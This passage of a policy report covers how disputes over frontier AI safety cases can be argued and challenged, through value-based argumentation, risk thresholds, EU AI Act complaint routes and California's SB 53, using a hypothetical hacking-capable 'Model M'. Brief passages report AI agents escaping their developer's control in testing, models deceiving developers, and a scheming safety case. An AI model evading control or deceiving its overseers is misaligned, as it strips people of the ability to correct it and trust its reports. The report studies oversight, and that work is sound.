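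An audience that ranks life above property ignores the objection. One that ranks property higher takes the objection seriously, but for that reason it also accepts the reply. Both audiences conclude that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it.

If the developer of Model M answers the patients with C, it gives them a reason based on equality, which will not persuade anyone who ranks protection higher. It could instead change the release so that Model M refuses to help with hacking unless the user is a verified defender, and argue that patients are then no more exposed than before. This reply promotes protection, as objection B does, so it defeats B for every audience. Unless somebody can fault the reply, all six audiences accept the release.

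### Checking every audience

Computing what one audience accepts is quick. Finding out whether at least one audience, or every audience, accepts an argument can be much harder, because *k* values can be ranked in *k*! ways, which is more than 3.6 million for ten values.

Paul Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding subjective acceptance is NP-complete. A computer can easily check whether an argument survives under a given ranking, but nobody knows a method that always quickly finds a ranking under which it does. Deciding objective acceptance is co-NP-complete. One ranking under which the argument fails is enough to rule out objective acceptance, but confirming it may require something close to an exhaustive search.

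Dunne conjectured that the problems become easy when no more than two arguments share any value. Kim and colleagues disproved this, but found a fast method for cases where the arguments can also be split into two groups with no attacks inside either group.

These results matter little for a dispute like the one over Model M. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values, and even five values give only 120 rankings. The parties will take much longer to agree on the arguments and the value each one promotes than a computer will take to check the rankings.

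### Facts and disputed facts

Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank first. People may choose whether to rank life or property higher, but someone who rejects a fact because it is inconvenient has stopped arguing rationally. Suppose a critic says that Hal put Carla's life in danger by taking her insulin. If Carla had plenty of insulin, the objection fails even for an audience that ranks life above every value except fact.

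For Model M, consider a factual argument D: the model gives criminals no help that they cannot already get from free models. D attacks B and defeats it under every ranking, so all six audiences would accept the release. Now the evaluator puts forward E, that Model M does give criminals help they cannot get elsewhere. D and E contradict each other, and since both are factual, no ranking of values can decide between them. The result depends on which is true:

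| Argument | Audiences that accept it if D is true | Audiences that accept it if E is true |
|---|---|---|
| A: release widely | 6 | 4 |
| B: do not, because it exposes outsiders | 0 | 3 |
| C: restriction concentrates power | 6 | 6 |

Bench-Capon therefore distinguishes four grades of acceptance. An argument may hold for every ranking of values or only for some, and in each case it may hold regardless of the facts or only if they turn out a certain way. C has the strongest grade. A holds for every ranking, but only if D is true.

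He lets the person who needs persuading believe whichever version of the facts suits them, but does not let the other side do the same. A patient who ranks protection first can therefore refuse the release until the developer has established D. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the rules for safety cases already do.

The table also shows which evidence is worth collecting. Proof of D would satisfy everybody, so the developer has good reason to pay for a comparison with free models. Proof of E would settle the factual dispute but leave the audiences divided over values, and no further test of Model M could reconcile them.

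Giving facts such priority is risky when people disagree about what counts as a fact. If the developer could register "a score of 38 is safe enough" as a fact, that claim would defeat every objection based on values. It belongs among the value arguments because "safe enough" is a judgement of value, even though the score itself is a fact.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, apply the same order, facts before values, to British road policy. The government could install speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or train drivers, which costs money. The facts to settle first are whether drivers will slow down and whether slower driving will reduce deaths. When both are true, a government that puts its budget first and ranks life above freedom installs the cameras. If it ranks freedom above life instead, it does nothing, because it cannot afford the training and will not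 accept the intrusion.

If drivers ignored the cameras, the first government would still install them, but its reason would then be that they help its budget. A decision can stay the same when the facts change, even though the reason for it changes completely. An authority that approved Model M should therefore publish its reasons along with its decision.

### How much risk is acceptable

A ranking of values doesn't account for the size of the danger or the benefit. An audience that ranks protection first rejects the release of Model M however small the danger, but most real patients would accept some risk, up to a limit, for a large enough benefit.

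Atkinson and Bench-Capon modelled the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. About half of second players reject any offer below 30% of the sum, giving up money for fairness or pride. In the model, the second player treats any offer below a certain threshold as an insult. With different value rankings for cooperative, trading and solitary ways of life, the model came close to the behaviour observed in 15 small-scale societies, although those results were already known when the model was built.

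A threshold for AI risk works in a similar way. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from each type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between the total with the model and the total without it.

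Suppose criminals attack hospitals 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If Model M raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises by $50 million, to $150 million. The developer and the civil group might both accept this calculation and still reach opposite verdicts, if the developer would tolerate $100 million of added harm and the group no more than $10 million.

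They can agree on a release without agreeing on a limit. If restricting Model M to vetted users cut the added harm to a fifth, the harm would be $10 million, which would satisfy both. The objections would then come from those who care most about C.

In practice the parties will rarely agree on the figures either. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. They describe their inputs as illustrative and do not want the calculation to decide releases. With so much uncertainty, a party that wants a lenient limit can get one by arguing for a low estimate, and its opponents may spend months disputing the estimate instead of the limit.

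The choice of baseline can also hide a disagreement about values. Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. They warn that total risk could then rise unnoticed, because each release adds only a little to the last. The developer of Model M might show that its model is barely more dangerous than a rival's. The patients could accept this but reply that the rival's model was already too dangerous.

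### Who should set the limit

In American aviation, Federal Aviation Administration guidance limits catastrophic failures, those that would prevent a safe flight and landing, to one per billion flight-hours. In frontier AI, companies mostly set their own thresholds, and Ziosi and colleagues note that these are usually based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm.

The thresholds differ in kind as well as in strictness. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three companies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines its "High" level by abilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defines its threshold by whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without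 crossing Google DeepMind's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave a framework with the "severe scale" wording a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework did not define severe harm.

Several groups have argued that the companies should not be the ones to choose:

- **Regulators.** According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), regulators should in principle set the tolerable level of risk through democratically legitimate processes. Until they do, developers should state their own limits openly and consult the public.
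- **Third parties.** *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds. Its own argument is that attitudes to risk vary too much between sectors, institutions and countries for industry to decide alone.
- **Civil society.** The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for clear limits on risks that nobody should accept, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports.

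A red line is closer to Bench-Capon's rankings than a threshold is, because no amount of benefit can justify crossing it. Red lines suit dangers that almost everyone ranks first, such as mass death. The risk from Model M is more ordinary in size, and people who reject it whatever the benefit would also have to reject many other useful products.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that every company must meet, with a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter limits. This allows for some disagreement about values, and it removes the pressure on a careful company to match a careless one. But somebody must still choose the minimum, and a patient whose own limit is stricter gains nothing from knowing that every company has met it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that no organization has yet published a set of thresholds that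 all sides accept, although governments made this a goal at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

### Whether acceptance becomes a matter of taste

A critic can object that this approach turns safety into a matter of taste. If Model M is acceptable to one audience but not another, the developer can find an audience that ranks benefit first and announce that its safety case has been accepted. Atkinson and Bench-Capon lend the objection some support, since they describe disagreement over preferring vanilla ice cream as the same type as disagreement over preferring equality to economic growth.

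The defence rests on the philosopher John Searle's idea of direction of fit. Beliefs have to fit the world, and since there is only one world, questions of fact have right answers. Through actions, people try to make the world fit what they want, and fully informed, rational people can still want different things. The framework separates these two kinds of disagreement. On this account, evidence can settle the dispute over D and E for Model M, but not the dispute between an audience that ranks protection first and one that ranks benefit first.

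This is a good reply to the charge that anything goes. An argument that loses under every ranking is indefensible, and a factual error defeats a case whatever its author's values. But the reply does not settle which ranking an authority should use. The developer's ranking decides what happens to the patients, so the choice is not a private one. An authority would need a fair procedure for choosing between rankings, and the framework does not provide one.

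Courts regularly choose between values and give reasons for their choices. In *Pierson v Post*, decided in New York in 1805, Post was chasing a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The majority found for Pierson because Post had never possessed the fox, a rule that kept the law clear. The minority would have protected hunting as a useful activity. Atkinson and Bench-Capon observe that preferences between values change with time and place, so a later court may decide a similar case differently. Likewise, a regulator in one country might accept a safety case that a regulator elsewhere rejects, without either having made a mistake.

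### Arguing about the values themselves

Bench-Capon's original framework assumes that it is settled which value each argument promotes, and that everyone accepts all the values as worthwhile. The civil group might dispute both assumptions. It could say that A promotes the developer's profit, not public benefit. *Arguments about Values* (Verheij, 2013) extends the framework so that people can argue about whether accepting an argument promotes a value.

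Another extension lets the parties argue about the ranking. In Sanjay Modgil's extended argumentation frameworks, an argument can attack another argument's attack. The patients could argue that protection should outrank equality in this case because they cannot opt out of the risk. If that argument is accepted, C no longer defeats B. The developer can answer it, and the authority has to explain its ranking in the same record as the rest of its decision.

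Atkinson and Bench-Capon also break a proposal into parts: the current circumstances, the action, the new circumstances it will bring about, the goal these achieve and the value they promote. Seventeen critical questions test these parts. Some are about facts, such as whether the action would have the stated effect, and others are about values, such as whether the action damages another value or whether the stated value is legitimate. PARMENIDES, an online consultation tool, presented government policies to the public in this form. It could therefore separate people who doubted that a policy would work from people who opposed its aims, which a simple count of objections could not do.

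*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) studies groups that must decide together when their members rank values differently. Majority voting on the rankings can produce a cycle, as debating in pairs can. Suppose three panel members rank the values, from highest to lowest, as follows: benefit, protection, equality; protection, equality, benefit; equality, benefit, protection. Majorities prefer benefit to protection, protection to equality, and equality to benefit, so the panel has no consistent ranking. This does no harm for Model M because A and C do not attack each other, so only the comparisons of benefit with protection and protection with equality affect the outcome. The panel can vote on those two and accept A, B and C, as the first audience does.

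Safety assurance does not seem to use value-based frameworks yet, but engineers have worked on related ideas. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on automated vehicles, introduces risk acceptance criteria that depend on the stakeholder, and describes the conflict between mobility and physical wellbeing as decisive for public acceptance. It suggests keeping one core assurance case and deriving different views of it for different readers. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) offers a template for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable, in the structured form that engineers use for safety arguments.

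A developer could combine these ideas with little effort by labelling each objection in its safety case with the value the objection appeals to, and listing the rankings of values under which the main claim survives. Model M's developer would then have to state on the first page that anyone who puts protection first has no reason to accept its case until it proves D or answers B.

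## Legal routes for challenging safety claims in the EU and California

Listing the rankings of values under which its safety case holds does not oblige a developer to answer patients who rank those values differently. The law determines whether it must answer anyone. Suppose that Model M's developer is a large company in California that also offers the model in the European Union. Both Californian law and the EU's AI Act then apply to it, because Article 2 of the Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

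In both the EU and California, officials can investigate and punish a developer after release, but the developer doesn't have to get its safety case approved beforehand. The two systems differ in how an outsider can get officials to act.

### What the AI Act asks of a model's provider

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that puts it on the market, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those capable enough to threaten health, safety or fundamental rights across the EU. Their providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under Article 51, regulators presume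 that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Suppose Model M is over that threshold.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 55 comes close to requiring a safety case, since a provider can hardly show that it has assessed and reduced a risk without presenting an argument. But the Act sets no maximum score on hacking tests. Someone who thinks Model M's threshold of 50 is too high would have to convince the Commission that the developer assessed the risk badly or did too little about it.

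### Complaints and alerts to the Commission

Article 89(2) gives downstream providers, meaning companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model, the right to complain. A firm that sells hospital software running on Model M would qualify. Its complaint has to name the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, cite the provisions at issue and explain why the firm thinks the model provider broke them.

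The Commission opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026, two days before its powers began. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complaint can allege breaches of Articles 53 to 55 and should include evidence where possible. Complainants must give a name and contact details. The Commission promises to issue a reference number, treat the complaint confidentially, and notify the complainant if the complaint is ineligible or outside its remit, but it does not promise to share what it concluded about a valid complaint.

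Downstream providers are an odd choice to protect the public. They know a lot about how the model behaves in their own products, and they suffer if it fails. But they also depend on the developer for access and prices, and many would rather settle a problem privately than accuse their supplier of breaking the law. A hospital software firm might complain that the developer withheld documentation it needed, but it has less reason to complain that criminals can use Model M against hospitals that aren't its customers.

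The other formal trigger is an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Like a complaint, the alert must give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission has recruited 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. An alert needs at least a simple majority of members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which is 31 votes with a full panel.

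After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers once it has informed the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not have to act. The panel is therefore an adviser in the table of roles at the start. Still, an alert is harder to ignore than a letter from the public, because the Commission chose the experts and would have to explain to governments why it disagreed with most of those experts.

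#### Whether Article 85 reaches general-purpose models

Article 85 appears to solve the patients' problem. It lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on the market. Neither Article 85 nor Recital 170, which explains it, limits this right to people harmed by the infringement, so complainants would not have to prove standing as petitioners in American nuclear cases do.

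Article 85 complaints go to market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. A general-purpose model is a component of such a system, and Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on these models. People can use the Article 85 form in the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* for complaints about certain AI systems, but not for infringements of the model rules in Articles 53 to 55.

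The Commission's reading seems stronger, though only the EU's courts can settle the question. The legislators wrote a separate complaint right for general-purpose models in Article 89 and gave it only to downstream providers, which would have been pointless if everybody already had one. There is still a reasonable argument against the Commission. Article 85 covers infringements of "this Regulation", without exceptions, and Article 55 is part of the regulation. One could also treat the AI Office as the relevant authority whenever it is the only enforcer.

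Two indirect paths remain. If the developer also runs a chatbot built on Model M, the patients can complain about the chatbot, but only under the rules for AI systems, which do not cover the model's evaluations. Article 88 also lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model if the authority needs this to do its own job, so a patients' group could try to persuade its authority to ask.

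### What the Commission can do with a complaint

Once the Commission takes an interest, it has powers that no evaluator has obtained by contract:

- **Information (Article 91).** It can demand the documentation that the Act requires, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can also ask it to send such a request.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If that information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code.
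- **Measures (Article 93).** It can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission may talk to the provider before it sends a request or demands a measure. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Model M's developer might, for example, commit to checking the identity of anyone who asks for help with hacking. The complainant has no formal part in these talks.

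Article 101 backs the powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses information or access, gives misleading answers or ignores a measure. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

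The Commission is therefore an adjudicator, but it usually acts after the model is on the market. It also investigates, tests and decides, so it is less neutral than the adjudicator in Prakken's game. The developer's rights to be heard and to appeal protect it against this, but a hospital software firm whose complaint is unsuccessful has no right of appeal under the Act. Since the Commission handles complaints confidentially, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has received few complaints or is examining many.

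### External assessment under the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how a provider should evaluate a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet Article 55, while other providers have to show this some other way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

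That chapter lists offensive hacking among the risks every signatory must assess. The signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case asked for a statement of such conditions and did not find one.

Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to running their own tests. There are two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early, for example with a public call of 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is sensible because experts are scarce, but it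 could encourage companies to search half-heartedly.

After release, signatories have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. This includes its written reasoning, where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data or deliberately causing disruption. A company can normally delay publication of a finding for no more than 30 business days.

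These clauses may be more useful to an independent researcher than the complaint procedure. They resemble the safe harbour that researchers asked for at the workshop in October 2024. But the developer still chooses who gets access, and only the Commission can enforce the Code, which it does indirectly by finding that a signatory has breached the Act.

### California's SB 53

California's main law on frontier models is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish what they do and penalizes them if they mislead people about it, whereas the AI Act gives a regulator the power to judge a provider's work.

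Under section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets its thresholds, reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model, and uses outside assessors. The company must publish material changes within 30 days, with reasons. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part.

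The law doesn't set the thresholds. Model M's developer could set the limit at 50 or at 80, as long as its framework explains how the developer chose it. If the developer later raised the limit, it would have to justify the change publicly, but nobody has the power to reject the justification.

Section 22757.12(e) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own framework. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, and Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure seems to have been one. It also means that an investigator needs to find out what the company knew at the time, which published documents rarely show.

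The developer can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes under the law, but must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must keep the full version for five years, so an official who suspects that a redaction hid a misleading claim can still check.

#### What counts as catastrophic

The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, which matters a good deal for Model M. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight".

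If a criminal uses Model M to write a cyberattack on hospitals and directs each step, the attack has human oversight. It could shut down a hundred hospitals and still fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers expert help with weapons but not with hacking. The definition would cover an attack that Model M ran by itself. The developer's safety case is mainly about criminals, so much of it may fall outside the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, though the ban on false claims about following its framework might still apply.

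The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The developer's factual argument D, that free models already give criminals the same help, would not meet this exclusion. The legislature evidently did not want developers to excuse one model by pointing to another.

#### Incident reports and employees

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can send reports too. Under section 22757.13, the Office "shall review" developers' reports but "may review" the public's, so it does not have to review a report from an outsider.

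Reportable incidents are mostly harms that have already happened, such as injury caused by loss of control of a model. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which damaged a company's systems but injured no one, would have to qualify another way, for instance because the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual summary without names.

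Employees have better rights. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code protect staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation, the only continuing duty to reply in either system.

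An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. These protections don't cover conversations with outside evaluators, the kind of contact behind the OpenAI dismissals, because evaluators are not on the list of protected recipients.

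#### Enforcement by the Attorney General

Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which applies when a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement, doesn't report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The amount depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion. The penalty section includes no power to order the developer to change its tests.

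Other Californian laws do provide that power. Rob Bonta's November complaint against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack cited the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the first covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants injunctions, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. Each penalty is much smaller than under SB 53, but a court could order OpenAI to test its models differently.

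The nuisance claim would also bring a court closer to deciding whether a developer's risks are acceptable. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, government bodies and people online outweighs its benefit to society. To rule on that, a judge would have to weigh the benefit of a developer's work against the danger to outsiders, which SB 53 doesn't require anyone to do.

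During the investigation, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure counts the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. When he served his subpoena, Bonta also invited anyone with information about such incidents to contact his office, so researchers can at least send him what they have.

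### Auditors under SB 813 and AB 1405

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI companies. Neither requires a developer to have a safety case audited.

SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing AI risk. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or security lapses. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated organization may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. It must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding.

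Under Section 8898.4, developers do not have to hire one of these organizations to release a model, and designation is not an endorsement of any AI system. If someone later sues over harm, an audit that met the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

An earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given audits much more force by granting a developer whose model had a certificate a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care. A patient injured in an attack carried out with Model M's help would then have had to rebut that presumption, although she had no part in the audit and might not have been able to read it. The legislature dropped the presumption, so a private auditor's decision does not shift the burden of proof onto the public.

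From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to carry out a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether Model M's developer follows its SB 53 framework would seem to count, but an investigation into whether the model is dangerous, such as METR's work on sabotage, might not.

The signed text, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, sets several rules on independence. Auditors may not:

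- take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement;
- audit a system or process that they helped design or run;
- look for a job with the company while working on its audit;
- assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the matter under audit.

The fee for the audit does not count as a conflict of interest. The conflict rule might be a problem for a firm like Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic, if its evaluations ever counted as covered audits. A draft of the law would have barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking a job there during the audit, so they could start negotiating as soon as it ends.

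Each report must list what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access, which helps readers see what the verdict rests on. But the auditor has a duty to give the report to the company under audit, and the law does not require either of them to publish it.

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the register or refer the matter to the Attorney General. Before removal, the auditor gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants follow their profession's rules instead, and the state Board of Accountancy investigates them.

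### The routes side by side

| Route | Who may act | What they may allege | Who decides | Is a reply owed? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 89(2) | Downstream providers | Breach of Articles 53 to 55 | European Commission | Only if the complaint is ineligible or outside its remit | None for the complainant in the Act |
| AI Act, Article 90 | Scientific panel, by majority | A concrete risk at EU level, or a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk | European Commission | The AI Office must tell the AI Board of any measure | None for the panel |
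| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | On the Commission's reading, breaches involving AI systems only | AI Office or a national authority | Only if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit | None in Article 85, though other remedies remain open |
| AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | European Commission | Breach of the rules, or systemic risk | European Commission | The provider has a right to be heard | The provider can go to the EU's courts |
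| SB 53, public report | Anyone | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, if it chooses to review | No | None |
| SB 53, employee report | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from catastrophic risk, or breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authority or the company | Monthly updates, through a large developer's internal channel | She can sue over retaliation |
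| SB 53, civil penalty | Attorney General | Missing documents, banned statements, unreported incidents, breach of the company's framework | A court | The developer must answer in court | Ordinary appeal |
| AB 1405, from 2029 | Any individual | Misconduct by a registered auditor | Government Operations Agency | No | The auditor can contest removal |

Most rights of appeal belong to companies. This is partly justified, because a fine or recall takes something from a company, while rejecting a complaint takes away nothing the complainant already had. But it also means that officials who wrongly fail to act rarely have to defend that decision, whereas an American nuclear licensing board must defend its decision to reject a contention.

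### A researcher's doubt about Model M

None of the 100 hacking tasks involves hospital equipment. The university researcher who noticed this suspects that Model M would do much better against old infusion pumps and scanners than against the well-defended systems in the test, and that the score of 31 therefore understates the danger.

In the EU, she can't complain under Article 89 because she isn't a downstream provider. Her university might qualify if it built its own hospital security tool on Model M and put it into service, but its complaint would have to explain why it qualifies. Otherwise, she needs a downstream provider, such as the hospital software firm, to complain. The complaint would allege that the developer breached Article 55 by leaving an obvious group of targets out of its evaluation.

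She could also write to members of the scientific panel. Pointing out missing tasks won't persuade its 31 experts that there is a concrete risk at EU level, but a demonstration on a dozen real devices in her laboratory might. If the developer has signed the Code, she can apply for the model version with the fewest safeguards, run that demonstration without fear of a lawsuit, and publish it within weeks.

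If the panel sends an alert, the AI Office can test Model M on hospital equipment itself. The main strength of the European route is that a public body would then check her hypothesis directly, whatever the developer thought of it. Nobody would have to tell her the result, but if she was right, the Commission could ask the developer to add safeguards or restrict the model.

In California she has no obvious way to pursue her doubt. The developer must publish a way for people to contact it, but need not answer. The Office of Emergency Services takes reports of incidents, and there hasn't been one yet. She can write to the Attorney General, who would want to know which statement was false, but the claim that Model M solved 31 of 100 tasks is true. Her case is stronger if the developer promised in its framework to run tests on critical infrastructure, because that surely includes hospitals, and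 the developer would then have broken its own rules. If it promised only "a range of realistic tasks", it can probably say that it acted in good faith.

The engineer knows that the team dropped ten tasks the model had solved. If her job includes assessing these risks, SB 53 protects her if she reports to the Attorney General that the company misdescribed its compliance with the framework. In the EU, she can use the Commission's anonymous whistleblower tool, which is open to people with professional ties to a provider. Her evidence would suit California's law better than the researcher's because it shows dishonesty and not just a gap in the tests.

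The civil group gets the least from both systems. Californian law lets the developer choose the threshold, and choosing a particular number is not a false or misleading statement. The Commission could in principle find that a limit of 50 leaves too much systemic risk, but the patients cannot make it consider the question. They could ask a national authority to raise the question with the Commission, or look for a downstream provider who shares their view.

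### Other states and Congress

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, which are voluntary in California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closer to California's SB 53. It relies on published safety protocols, incident reports and the state's attorney general, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The Act gives private individuals no right to sue. An audit could uncover the ten missing tasks without any complaint, while a short reporting deadline mainly helps after something has gone wrong.

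All of the state laws are vulnerable to federal action. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the federal government can challenge one in court. Congress could also override state law, and Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states regulating AI. Newsom and large AI companies have asked Congress for national standards, but MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled in September.

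SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. For incident reports, a developer may also choose to follow a federal standard instead, if the Office of Emergency Services has found it at least substantially equivalent. A developer that does this and then fails to meet the federal standard also breaks California law, so the state's Attorney General could still sue. SB 53 also bars cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, therefore could not pass an ordinance giving residents a hearing on such a risk before a model is released.

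A federal law could keep, narrow or abolish these routes, depending on its wording. If Congress replaced only the state rules written for AI, California could still bring claims such as public nuisance. If Congress barred all state action over the safety of frontier models, no Californian official could take a developer to court on behalf of the researcher, the engineer or the patients, who would depend on whatever Congress provided instead.

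## How disputes over safety claims close and reopen

A dispute closes when it no longer affects a decision, even if no one has won the argument. For example, when an official rejects a researcher's complaint about Model M, the complaint is closed, but the researcher may still be right.

*Scientific Controversies* (1987), which the philosophers H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan edited, is a collection of studies of how disputes over science and technology came to an end. Its contributors describe five ways:

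| Way of closing | What ends the dispute | Example from Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | One position proves correct by the standards that apply to the question | A careful comparison shows that free models already give criminals the same help |
| Consensus | The parties come to agree, whether or not their reasons are good | The developer and the evaluator both accept the score of 38 |
| Procedure | A person or body with authority ends the dispute under a rule | A public authority approves the release |
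| Negotiation | The parties accept a compromise that none of them thinks ideal | The developer limits Model M to vetted users, and the civil group drops its campaign |
| Loss of interest | People stop arguing | A newer model replaces Model M |

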